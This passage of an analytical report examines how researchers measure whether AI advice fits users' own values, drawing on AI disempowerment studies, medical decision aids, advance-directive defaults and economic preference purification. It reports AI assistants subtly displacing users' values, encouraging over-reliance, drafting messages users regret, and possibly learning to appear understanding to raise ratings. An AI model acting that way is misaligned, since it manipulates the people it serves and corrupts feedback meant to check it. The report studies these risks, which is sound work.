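The third chatbot is possible because one value can support either option. In one dilemma, someone in a dead-end job gets a better-paid offer from a company with questionable ethics. The two values in this dilemma are achievement and universalism, which is Schwartz's term for concern for the welfare of all people and nature. Park and colleagues wrote an argument for each combination of value and option, paraphrased in the table.

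| | Appeal to universalism | Appeal to achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the job | You would keep your skills away from a firm that does harm | You would build a reputation you can be proud of |
| Take the job | You could push for better conduct from the inside | You would earn more and show what you can do |

A participant who scores higher on universalism could accept either argument in the first column. Park and colleagues assume that this participant's values favour rejecting the job. That is a reasonable guess about most people with that profile, but this participant might think they could do more good by joining the company.

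The rule also leaves out how much each option serves each value. In the first version of the job offer, someone who gives achievement a weight of 0.55 values it more than closeness to their partner, so the questionnaire rule favours accepting. But declining has the higher total, because accepting lowers closeness by six points, while declining lowers achievement by only four.

After reading the replies to each dilemma, participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They most often picked the one that matched only their reasons (40 percent), even though it recommended against the option their values supposedly favoured. They picked the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31 percent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 percent of the time. The first chatbot's lead over each of the others was statistically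 significant.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, as long as it appeals to something they care about. The questionnaire may instead have often picked the wrong option. The researchers did not record what participants would have decided themselves, so the third chatbot may sometimes have recommended what they already wanted to do.

People may also like having a principled reason to do what benefits them. Participants tended to score higher on concern for others than on achievement. For those who did, the third chatbot would say that taking the better-paid job could help others, or that charging a friend for a piano performance would protect the friendship. Its lead was larger in dilemmas like these, which fits this explanation but does not rule out the other two.

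The researchers then described new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Participants could choose one of the three chatbots or refuse them all, without seeing what any of them would write. Across the same six tasks, they refused all three in 12 percent of cases when the chatbot would only give advice and in 38 percent when it would act for them. In a different set of tasks, where the chatbot would draft a message for them to review, they refused in 27 percent. Someone may therefore consult a chatbot that matches their values but be unwilling to let it act for them.

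Participants with the strongest value priorities were also more likely to refuse. The third with the largest gaps between their scores on the competing values refused advice 17 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the third with the smallest gaps. For drafting, the figures were 41 and 16 percent. The value-consistency standard should be easiest to apply to people with clear priorities, but in this study they were the least interested in an adviser matched to them.

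The adviser cannot have influenced the answers to a questionnaire taken in advance. But the questionnaire works best when the two values clearly oppose each other, and such cases seem to be uncommon. Park and colleagues had two AI models sort 200 everyday dilemmas. One classified only 57 as conflicts between opposing values, and the other only 49. Most of the rest involved values that are compatible in Schwartz's theory, such as caring for one person and keeping a family secure. The job offer is a conflict between opposing values if it sets achievement against closeness to the partner. If the person mainly wants the salary to make the household more secure, the values are compatible and a questionnaire helps less.

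### Looking for values in conversations

Sharma and colleagues worked only from conversations, without a questionnaire. They call a value judgment inauthentic if it departs from the person's own values. In their example, someone thinks a forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI assistant pressures them, without their realising it, into believing that economic needs should come first. Anthropic's summary of the study gives an example closer to the job offer, in which someone deciding whether to quit their job starts to give more weight to pay or job titles than to creative fulfilment, which they actually value.

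A researcher can't tell whether a conversation distorted someone's value judgments without knowing what the person valued in the first place, and conversations rarely show this. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and influences how the patient understands their own health, so the doctor could override the patient's wishes but might never do so. Similarly, a conversation has potential for value-judgment distortion when a user hands over moral judgments, or the understanding of their own values, to an AI system.

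The researchers used one Claude model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for technical help, and another to rate the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In validation, over 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is not a very demanding standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

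| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Evidence of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential for value-judgment distortion was much more common, appearing in about 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

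Detecting no value-judgment distortion is weak evidence that none occurred. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could count a case only if the user recognised the problem and wrote about it in the same conversation. They also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They report ratings for conversations in that set with signs of actual value-judgment distortion, which implies that they found some.

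The instructions for the rating model compare two reasons an AI system might give for recommending a job. One is that the user said they value stability, which applies the user's stated value. The other is that the job pays more, which assumes that money should take priority, and the user may never have agreed to that. Only the second reply has potential for value-judgment distortion, although both have some potential to distort the user's action.

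But an AI system's questions can influence which values the user states. If the system asks only what excites the user about the new job, and the user says they would love to lead a team, the system can recommend accepting the job for that reason and still pass the test.

The instructions also call for a rating of "none" for value-judgment distortion potential if the AI system helps users clarify their values and offers several perspectives without telling them what to think. Rahman and colleagues gave their "thinking partners" much the same role, and people still rated personal ambition higher afterwards. Sharma and colleagues' method would probably have rated many of those conversations "none".

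The method can also flag conversations in which the user's values never change. In one example from the instructions, a user asks over eight messages whether they were wrong or selfish in a conflict about work and their sister's wedding. This counts as moderate potential because the user keeps asking the AI system to judge them, though they might still reach the conclusion their own values support. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, so their rates measure how often people put themselves at risk of distortion, not how often their values changed.

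### What regret can reveal

Sharma and colleagues found people who clearly expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. The recipients were romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

When people judge a particular action after taking it, they know what it was like, so a researcher can learn something that a questionnaire cannot show. The comment "It wasn't me" is especially informative because it suggests that the message did not express what the person wanted to say.

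But Sharma and colleagues go too far when they say that regret indicates a misaligned action or value judgment. Many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or worse arguments, and some of the users who sent them might have been happy with the same message if it had received a warm reply. Likewise, if the new employer goes bankrupt after three months, the person with the job offer may wish they had stayed, even though accepting fitted their values and the facts available at the time. They might also regret moving because their values have since changed, which again raises the question of whether to judge the decision by their earlier or later values.

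A lack of regret is even weaker evidence about whether advice fit a user's own values. Most of the users who came to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories continued to believe them. People may also feel regret without returning to the conversation to mention it. Regret is least likely to reveal self-confirming advice, because the person judges the decision by the values that the advice changed.

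User ratings have the same problem. Users rated conversations with potential for distortion above average, but rated those with signs of actual value-judgment or action distortion below average. Anthropic presents this as a difference between how users see these conversations at the time and how they experience them later. That may be right, but regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify actual distortion. People who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs up, so the lower ratings partly result from how the researchers selected the cases.

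### Asking people whether an AI system shares their values

Another option is to ask the user directly. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a questionnaire about *perceived value alignment*, or how far a person who has seen an AI system behave thinks its values, goals and preferences agree with their own. In their opening example, a digital assistant follows its user's usual rules and refuses a student's request for more time on a thesis after a family emergency, although the user would have made an exception.

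The researchers collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 13 with the help of experts, participants and statistical tests. People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5. Eight items measure *value understanding*, such as whether the system can see things from the user's perspective. The other five measure *value manifestation*, or whether the system's actions reflect what the user wants. These five are all worded negatively, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so the researchers reverse their scores. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

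Hegemann and colleagues wanted a clear definition of values partly because other researchers often don't give one. They cite *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a substitute for them, yet 90 percent treated values as measurable.

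The review also reports that 53 percent of the papers treated values as unchanging, but this figure is less reliable because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time on average. Smart and colleagues found the papers through citations of four influential ones, at least three of which were about training AI on human feedback. This probably made them more likely to find papers that rely on preferences.

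Hegemann and colleagues distinguish values from preferences in their definition, but their participants' answers instead separated whether the system seemed to understand the person from whether it did what the person wanted. A low score therefore cannot show whether advice conflicts with someone's values or only with the option they currently prefer. Suppose the person with the job offer is excited about accepting, but the AI system recommends declining because declining better fits their commitment to their partner. If they reject the recommendation, the score for value manifestation goes down, even if the system is right about their values.

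The scale is also affected by ordinary mistakes. In one test, people read a conversation in which an AI travel agent planned a cheap trip to London, England, or one in which it chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Scores for value manifestation differed by 0.96 standard deviations and scores for value understanding by 0.45. The second plan would rightly annoy users, but mainly because the system misunderstood the request. Across the study, people who found a system reliable and competent tended to give it higher scores for value manifestation (a correlation of 0.67).

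Hegemann and colleagues say researchers should use the scores only for comparisons, for example between two systems, because they have no data on what a normal score is. The scale might therefore show that people feel one adviser understands them better than another does, but it cannot show that someone was right to rely on either.

Another problem is that people answer the questions after seeing the advice. A person whom the adviser has persuaded to prefer accepting will probably agree that it wanted the same outcome they did. Hegemann and colleagues propose testing the scale as a way to train AI systems, but warn that a system might learn to appear understanding without understanding anyone. They recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression. Those measures would also need to detect whether a system had raised its score by changing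 what users want.

### When the three methods disagree

Suppose the person with the job offer scores higher on caring for people close to them than on achievement. They tell the AI system that they have wanted to lead a team for years, so it recommends accepting, and they are delighted.

Under Park and colleagues' rule, the advice does not fit the person's values, because accepting is the option linked to achievement. Under Sharma and colleagues' test, the system has not introduced a value of its own, because it used one the person mentioned. The person would probably give a high score on Hegemann and colleagues' scale.

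Suppose instead that the system recommends declining because family should come first, and the person is disappointed. The advice matches the questionnaire, but the system has introduced a value the person never mentioned, and its perceived-alignment score would probably be low. All three methods give a different result than before, and in both cases the questionnaire's result differs from the other two.

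The questionnaire seems the best of the three methods for studying whether advice changes people, because researchers can give it before and after the advice. A transcript can show where a value entered the conversation, and a rating can show whether the person felt understood. But applying the value-consistency standard requires knowing how much achievement and closeness matter to this person relative to each other, and how each option would affect both, which none of the three methods measures.

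### What Anthropic publishes about reliance and users' values

Anthropic's summary of the disempowerment study treats telling users what to prioritise as a risk, because "it may displace values they genuinely hold". Anthropic says the problem is mostly that users give up their own judgment, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

The instructions that Sharma and colleagues published for rating conversations illustrate what redirecting would involve. They show what the researchers count as good advice, though they are not instructions for how Claude should behave. In one example, a user is unsure whether to take a job, and the AI system asks what matters most to them in a job, what worries them about the offer, and how it fits their longer-term goals. If the user then reaches their own conclusion, the conversation counts as having no potential for action distortion. Phrases such as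 "you might consider" count as mild potential, and "you should" as moderate or severe.

This approach is stricter than the value-consistency standard in one respect. Advice can count as a risk even if it leads to the option the user's values favour, because the user may have handed over too much of the decision. It is more lenient in another, because a conversation can receive the best rating without anyone checking whether the user's final choice fits their values.

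Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the *preference model* used in Anthropic's training encourages this kind of advice. Developers often train AI systems with such a model, which scores possible replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 artificial conversations in which a reply could take over the user's judgment. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies and generated 32 new replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest neither reduced nor greatly increased the share of disempowering replies, even though Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

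The researchers used Claude to classify which replies were disempowering, and its classifications were not very consistent. It sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Preference models are also only part of the training, since developers now use written descriptions of how a model should behave too. Still, the result suggests that rewarding helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness is not enough to make an AI system leave value judgments to the user.

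Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It also thinks that changing the model is unlikely to solve the whole problem, and that users need to learn to recognise when they are giving up their own judgment.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that an AI system could check in with users periodically or remember what they value. A system that remembered this would be less likely to assume that the person with the job offer cares most about money. But if the memory came from earlier conversations, it could include values the system had helped to form. Giving users a questionnaire before their first conversation would keep those values out, but the system could still use the same answers to argue for either accepting or declining the offer.

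## What has medicine learned from judging decisions by the patient's values?

Medicine has used a version of the value-consistency standard for more than two decades. When several treatments are reasonable, researchers judge a decision by whether the patient understood the options and received the one that fitted what mattered to them. Their trials show that good information and simple exercises help more patients meet this standard. But they also show that the design of a form can change what patients choose, and that patients will still be comfortable with their choice.

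### Why the best treatment can depend on the patient

Many women with early breast cancer can choose between a mastectomy, which removes the breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and is followed by radiation. On average, women live equally long after either, but the treatments differ in how the body looks afterwards, whether radiation is needed, and how likely the cancer is to return in the breast. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) explain in *Measuring decision quality* that a hospital's mastectomy rate cannot show whether the right patients are having the operation. Two hospitals could have the same rate even if one listened carefully to its patients and the other ignored them.

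An international group of clinicians, patients and researchers therefore agreed to define the quality of such decisions by how well informed patients are and how well their treatment matches what matters most to them. Researchers call this match *values concordance* or *values congruence*. They use it to evaluate *patient decision aids*, such as booklets and websites that explain the benefits and harms of each option. Many aids include a *values-clarification exercise*, which might ask patients to rate how much they would mind each side effect.

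Medical researchers use the word "values" loosely. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) defines it as whatever matters to someone and is relevant to a health decision, from a religious principle to a feeling about one feature of a treatment. Some of these would count as preferences in this report, which affects how much a match between a patient's values and decision can prove.

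### Two ways to check for a match

Theresa Marteau, Elizabeth Dormandy and Susan Michie (2001) developed a widely used measure in *A Measure of Informed Choice*. For a prenatal screening test, researchers ask a woman factual questions about the test, ask whether she thinks having it would be good or bad for her, and record whether she has it. Her choice is classed as informed if she knows enough about the test and her decision matches her attitude, and as uninformed otherwise.

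Most people easily meet the values requirement. In *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, 99.2 percent of women made a choice in line with their attitude towards having the test. But that attitude is very close to a preference about whether to have it, so the result may not show that nearly everyone acts on their values. Someone would also meet the requirement if an AI system talked them into liking the idea of a new job and they then accepted it.

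The measure also does not account for people who are undecided. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* reports a survey of 275 women, of whom 56 had a neutral attitude. Of these, 35 had the test and 21 did not. The researchers excluded them when calculating informed choice. The share of women who acted in line with their attitude is 86 percent without the neutral group and 68 percent with it. Leaving out undecided people hides the cases where the value-consistency standard is least reliable.

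Sepucha and colleagues used a regression instead. They asked women treated for breast cancer to rate several goals from 0 to 10, then used these ratings and the stage of the cancer to predict which operation each woman had had. They counted a treatment as matching a woman's goals if the model gave it a probability of at least one half, which was the case for 89 percent of the women.

The two methods can disagree about the same patient. Let *K* be the importance a woman gives to keeping her breast, *R* to removing it for peace of mind, and *A* to avoiding radiation. For a woman with stage I cancer, the published results give roughly

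log-odds of mastectomy = *c* − 0.24*K* + 0.63*R* + 0.21*A*,

where *c* is a constant, set here at an invented −5. Suppose she rates keeping her breast 7, removing it for peace of mind 7 and avoiding radiation 3. Her log-odds are −5 − 1.68 + 4.41 + 0.63 = −1.64, which is a probability of about 16 percent. If she has a mastectomy, the regression method counts it as a mismatch. But suppose she also answers the factual questions well and thinks a mastectomy would be a good thing for her. If researchers adapted Marteau's measure to surgery, it would count the same decision as informed and consistent with her values.

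She may have had a reason that isn't in the model, such as her husband's terror that the cancer would return. Sepucha and colleagues chose to ask about the main trade-offs between the operations rather than things like a spouse's goals. A questionnaire about the job offer that did not mention the partner would miss much of what makes the decision hard.

Adding a requirement can also change the result for real patients. *Routinization of prenatal screening* classified a choice as informed only if the woman knew enough, acted in line with her attitude and had deliberated. By this standard, 75.3 percent of choices were informed. Another 48 women, or 9.3 percent, knew enough, had a positive attitude and took the test, but had not deliberated. Their choices count as informed under Marteau's measure, which does not require deliberation.

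A more basic weakness of the regression method is that it infers which treatment matches a set of goals from the treatments that patients with those goals received. If surgeons had steered every anxious patient towards mastectomy, the model would have classed mastectomy as the match for anxious patients. Sepucha and colleagues accept that the score describes how well the model fits the data, and they interpret it for groups, not individuals.

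They also collected the ratings about two and a half years after the decision. Women who had had a mastectomy rated removing the breast for peace of mind 9.3 on average, while women who had had a lumpectomy rated it 3.5. Some of that gap probably existed before the decision and explains their choices. But people also come to value what they have chosen, as the experiment with two job offers showed, so some of it could have developed after the operation. A score based on these ratings therefore cannot show whether a woman's treatment fitted the goals she had when she chose it.

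Sepucha and colleagues expected women whose treatment matched their values to be more confident and have fewer regrets, but found no clear difference. Confidence averaged 9.12 out of 10 among these women and 9.07 among the rest. In the matched group, 91 percent would probably or definitely have chosen the same surgery again, compared with 85 percent of the others. Most women in both groups were content, which left little room for a difference to appear.

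### What decision aids achieve

The largest body of evidence comes from the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, decision aids had these effects:

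| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choices that match the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely (95% interval 1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Feeling unclear about personal values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

If 40 in 100 patients made a choice that was informed and matched their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to 70. Part of this large improvement may come from knowledge alone. On Marteau's measure, a patient who learns the facts can move from uninformed to informed without changing their attitude or choice.

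Values-clarification exercises in particular have a much smaller effect. Witteman and colleagues reviewed 33 articles that tested 43 such exercises. In the 11 trials with usable data, the exercises lowered the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 6). They also made people feel somewhat less conflicted. The reviewers describe the data as moderate in quality, and hypothetical decisions heavily influenced the main results.

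The exercises that worked best used *multicriteria decision analysis*. The patient rates how much each outcome matters, and a program calculates which option best fits those ratings, like the earlier formula for the job offer. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation may explain why these exercises worked better. If a patient rates avoiding surgery highly, learns that tablets fit that rating, and then chooses tablets, the choice matches their stated values. But the patient may simply have followed the program, and their ratings may have been guesses.

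Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) report results that fit this concern in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. Their exercise, which tailors its questions to the patient's earlier answers, increased the match between values and choices, but patients did not feel clearer about their values or less conflicted about the decision.

Exercises that help patients clarify their values can also change those values, or at least what patients report. Witteman and colleagues found that the features people considered important varied with the exercise. In one trial with 604 men deciding about prostate cancer screening, an exercise based on choices between hypothetical tests made them slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important feature. It did not change whether they intended to be screened, so the same decision would be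 judged by a different standard.

More recent reviews do not settle this. Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025) looked only at tools for lung cancer screening. The latest review comes from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, which announced it in *Decision aids increasingly use quantitative preference activities to support patients' clinical decisions* (2026). It covers exercises that measure preferences numerically, but only 13 of its 50 studies were experiments, so Witteman and colleagues remain the better source for the size of the effect.

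Patients who use decision aids know more and take a more active part in decisions, and these benefits are worth having whatever the aids do to their values. But if the exercise that improves the match between values and choices also produces the values, a better match is weaker evidence of a good decision than it seems.

### Advance directives with an answer already marked

An *advance directive* is a legal document in which people set out the care they want if they become unable to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested whether people with incurable diseases have firm preferences about such a personal decision. They recruited 132 outpatients with serious lung and other chest diseases and randomly gave each patient one of three real directives.

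All three forms offered the same options. One had a cross already marking the goal of relieving pain and suffering, another had a cross marking the goal of extending life, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a marked answer by crossing it out and initialling another.

*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a later, larger trial that the same research group ran at 20 clinics. The trial randomised 515 patients, of whom 264 returned a valid directive. The table shows how many patients who returned a form chose comfort as their overall goal.

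| Answer already marked | First trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

These figures give a rough idea of how many patients had a settled preference. If the groups were alike and nobody chose comfort only because the form favoured extending life, then in the first trial 43 percent would have chosen comfort on either marked form, 23 percent would have chosen it on neither, and 34 percent would have gone with whichever form they received. In the larger trial, this last group is 26 percent. So most patients seem to have had a preference that a mark on a form would not change, while roughly a quarter to a third did not.

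The effect has also been found outside the United States. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 32.6 percent chose comfort when it was already marked on the form, compared with 16.3 percent when it was not.

Halpern and colleagues then phoned each of the 95 people who had returned a form in the first trial, explained defaults and how the forms differed, read out the person's answers and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Two people reconsidered, but neither changed their choices about care. One changed only the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never returned a new form. Two months later, average satisfaction with the planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

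This is a serious problem for anyone who treats calm endorsement as proof of a prior preference. Of the 77 percent who chose comfort on the form that favoured it, 34 percentage points, or 44 percent of that group, would not have done so on the opposite form. They stood by their choice just as firmly as the patients who would have chosen comfort anyway. When both kinds of patient are equally likely to endorse what they chose,

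Pr(settled preference | endorses the choice) = Pr(settled preference),

which means that the endorsement has added no information.

There are other explanations for why so few patients changed their answers. A new directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary, which is a lot to ask of someone very ill. Some patients may have taken the marked answer as a recommendation, or not wanted to tell a researcher that the mark had swayed them. These explanations weaken the claim that the patients had no preference. But the patients' endorsement still isn't evidence that the answers were their own to begin with, because someone might keep an answer just to avoid paperwork.

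Resistance is more informative because, under the same assumption, every patient who crossed out "extend life" and chose comfort had a preference that did not depend on the form. Similarly, if the person with the job offer declines after an AI system has argued for accepting, that is better evidence of a prior preference than if they accept and say the next day that they are happy with the decision. Disclosing the system's influence might not help much, since being told did not change the responses of these patients or of the people warned about biased writing assistants.

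*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* tested whether encouraging seriously ill people in hospital to deliberate would change their choices. Those encouraged to deliberate made much the same choices as those made to answer intuitively. The results are consistent with two explanations. Patients' preferences may have been settled already, or deliberation may have given them more reasons for whatever they were inclined to say.

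Later outcomes do not show which form was better. In the larger trial, the forms changed what patients chose but not how many days they spent alive and out of hospital, their quality of life or the cost of their inpatient care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Scott Halpern concludes that such choices "do not necessarily reflect deep-seated, well-ordered values". Many of these patients may still care deeply about both comfort and living longer but, like the person with the job offer, have no settled view of how much of one they would give up for the other.

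### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

If a patient can no longer decide and has left no instructions, relatives usually have to judge what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006) reviewed studies that compared patients' answers about hypothetical treatments with their relatives' guesses. The relatives guessed correctly 68 percent of the time.

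Annette Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed helping relatives with a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use survey data to estimate what people with similar characteristics want. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions to predict what that patient would choose.

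Scott Kim (2014) objected that a sizeable minority of people may have no preference to predict. He also pointed out that people give the same answer about future treatment only 60 to 80 percent of the time when asked again, and argued that nobody could show a predictor to be more accurate than that. This limit is slightly too strict. If someone chooses comfort 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will match only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts comfort will be right 80 percent of the time.

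But high accuracy would not answer the deeper objection. If one model were trained on directives that had comfort already marked and another on directives that favoured extending life, each could accurately predict the answers of new patients who filled in the form it was trained on. Yet the two models would disagree about many of the same people, because their predictions would partly reflect the forms.

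One reply is that somebody has to decide, and relatives face the same problem. A predictor is useful if it guesses better than a distressed relative would, even if it doesn't find a hidden preference in every patient. This is a fair point about patients who have a settled preference, and the directive trials suggest that most do. For the others, "more accurate than the relatives" has no clear meaning, because there is no single right answer.

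Defenders can also say that the aim is to work out what the patient *would* choose if they could, even if they never made the choice. That works if the patient would give the same answer however a doctor worded the question. If the answer would depend on the wording, someone has to decide which wording to imagine, and the patient's preferences cannot settle that. Developers could at least look for such cases by training a model on several versions of the question and reporting when its prediction changes with the wording. The family would then know that they were making the decision themselves rather than carrying out the patient's.

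Kim also argued that many people express their autonomy by trusting their family to decide, and would not want a prediction to overrule the family. Rid and Wendler's proposal can accommodate this if the predictor only informs the family. A person could also state on a form in advance whether they want anyone to use a predictor, although the form's default might influence their answer too.

A predictor of what unconscious patients would want has one advantage over an AI adviser. The patient never hears the prediction, so it cannot change what they want.

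## Can a person's true preferences be recovered from inconsistent choices?

A patient may choose comfort on one form and a longer life on another, so a doctor who wants to respect the patient's own preference must decide how to interpret both answers. Economists face the same problem with shoppers, savers and employees. Some try to identify which choices were mistakes and infer the person's preference from the rest. Others rely on a person's choices only where they stay the same however the options are described. Either approach could make the value-consistency standard workable if it produced a ranking that the questions and the advice had not helped to create.

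### Taking out the mistakes

*Preference purification* is the attempt to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if nothing had distorted their reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises several versions. In Thaler and Sunstein's version, a purified preference is the one a person would reveal if their attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control were not limited.

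The strongest case for purification involves household energy. In some markets, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product at different prices, but the tariffs are so complicated that customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It seems safe to assume they would rather pay less, and Infante and colleagues accept that economists can reasonably treat the more expensive choices as mistakes. But unlike most choices, this one can be assessed by price alone, without knowing anything about the customer's tastes.

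Parts of the job offer resemble the energy tariffs. If the person has misread the pension terms or forgotten that rents are higher in the new city, an AI system can point this out. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives an example from *Hamlet*, where Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted the wine but did not want to poison herself, so her choice was a mistake by her own preferences.

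Mistakes are harder to identify when everyone has the facts. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely than those who chose after lunch to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, even when the delivery time was the same. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, so some of the workers seem to have made a mistake. But the experiment does not show whether the mistake was choosing a Mars bar in the afternoon or an apple after lunch.

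Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to correct such choices mathematically. They imagined a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and whose only guide is a set of inconsistent answers the patient once gave about hypothetical treatments. The doctor would take three steps:

1. Fit the answers to a model of how people really choose. The model includes estimates of how far the patient overweights or underweights probabilities, and how much more a loss matters to them than an equal gain.
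2. Replace those estimates with the values that expected utility theory requires, so that probabilities count at face value and losses count the same as gains.
3. Use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient made. Someone who has just heard that an outcome has a 1 percent chance will say that its chance is 1 percent. They may choose *as if* the chance were higher, but that does not show that they misjudged it.

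Even someone who wants to follow expected utility theory may not know which choice to correct. Leonard Savage (1954) discussed a famous example, the Allais paradox:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

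Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Write *u* for how much a prize is worth to someone, and let winning nothing be worth zero. In both choices, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is

0.11*u*($500,000) − 0.10*u*($2.5 million).

A person who follows the theory must therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times (unless the difference is exactly zero), but the theory does not determine which. Savage had made the usual inconsistent choices himself. To resolve the conflict, he imagined a third version of the problem, considered what he preferred there, and changed his second choice to match. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this line of thought led to the only correct answer. Someone who imagined a different third version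 might have changed their first choice instead.

### A faultless reasoner in the cafeteria

Purification also assumes that removing all of a person's errors would leave a single consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who assume this treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Few economists would describe people that way, but the method works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences.

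Infante and colleagues test this idea on one of Thaler and Sunstein's own examples, a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose the food at the front of the counter. One customer, Joe, chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front, and would pay slightly more for it. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's purified preference.

To find it, she has to imagine someone with Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. Infante and colleagues call this person SuperReasoner. He has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact about nutrition. He also knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake.

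If there were a correct formula for combining health and enjoyment into one score, SuperReasoner could calculate which dessert was better. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose SuperReasoner considers everything and still cannot conclude that either dessert is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to the one at the front. He would make no error of reasoning by taking it, so even his choice could depend on how the desserts are displayed.

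A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary, and the director would have no reason to think that Joe had held that ranking all along.

The person with the job offer could be in the same position. Better information and a week to think would remove some mistakes, but they might still feel drawn to whichever they had just discussed, the career or their partner. If so, an AI system that decides what to discuss first has much the same influence as the director who arranges the counter.

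### Purified preferences without an inner agent

Hausman first replied in 2016 that purification does not need an inner rational agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought this was enough evidence that Joe really prefers fruit.

*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adds details to the story. When Joe is hungry in the cafeteria, he believes that small pleasures matter and that life should leave room for spontaneity. Later, no longer hungry, he notices his waistline in the mirror and regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. An economist who concludes that Joe really prefers fruit has to decide that Joe reasons better in front of the mirror. Joe could say which moment shows his true self,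 but his answer might also depend on where he is when asked.

Likewise, after lunch with an ambitious friend, the person with the job offer might want to go, but they might want to stay when they are lying awake beside their partner. Both moods are evidence of what they care about, and neither is obviously the one in which they reason correctly.

By 2022, Hausman had changed his mind and accepted that Thaler and Sunstein's position implies an inner rational agent, and that this conflicts with the evidence that people construct preferences. He would justify nudges with rules of thumb about what is usually good for people. For example, a double helping of chocolate mousse is worse for most middle-aged, overfed Americans than one helping or none. That rule may be wrong for a particular diner, but Hausman thinks it is a good enough reason to put the fruit at the front, since anyone who wants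 dessert can still have it.

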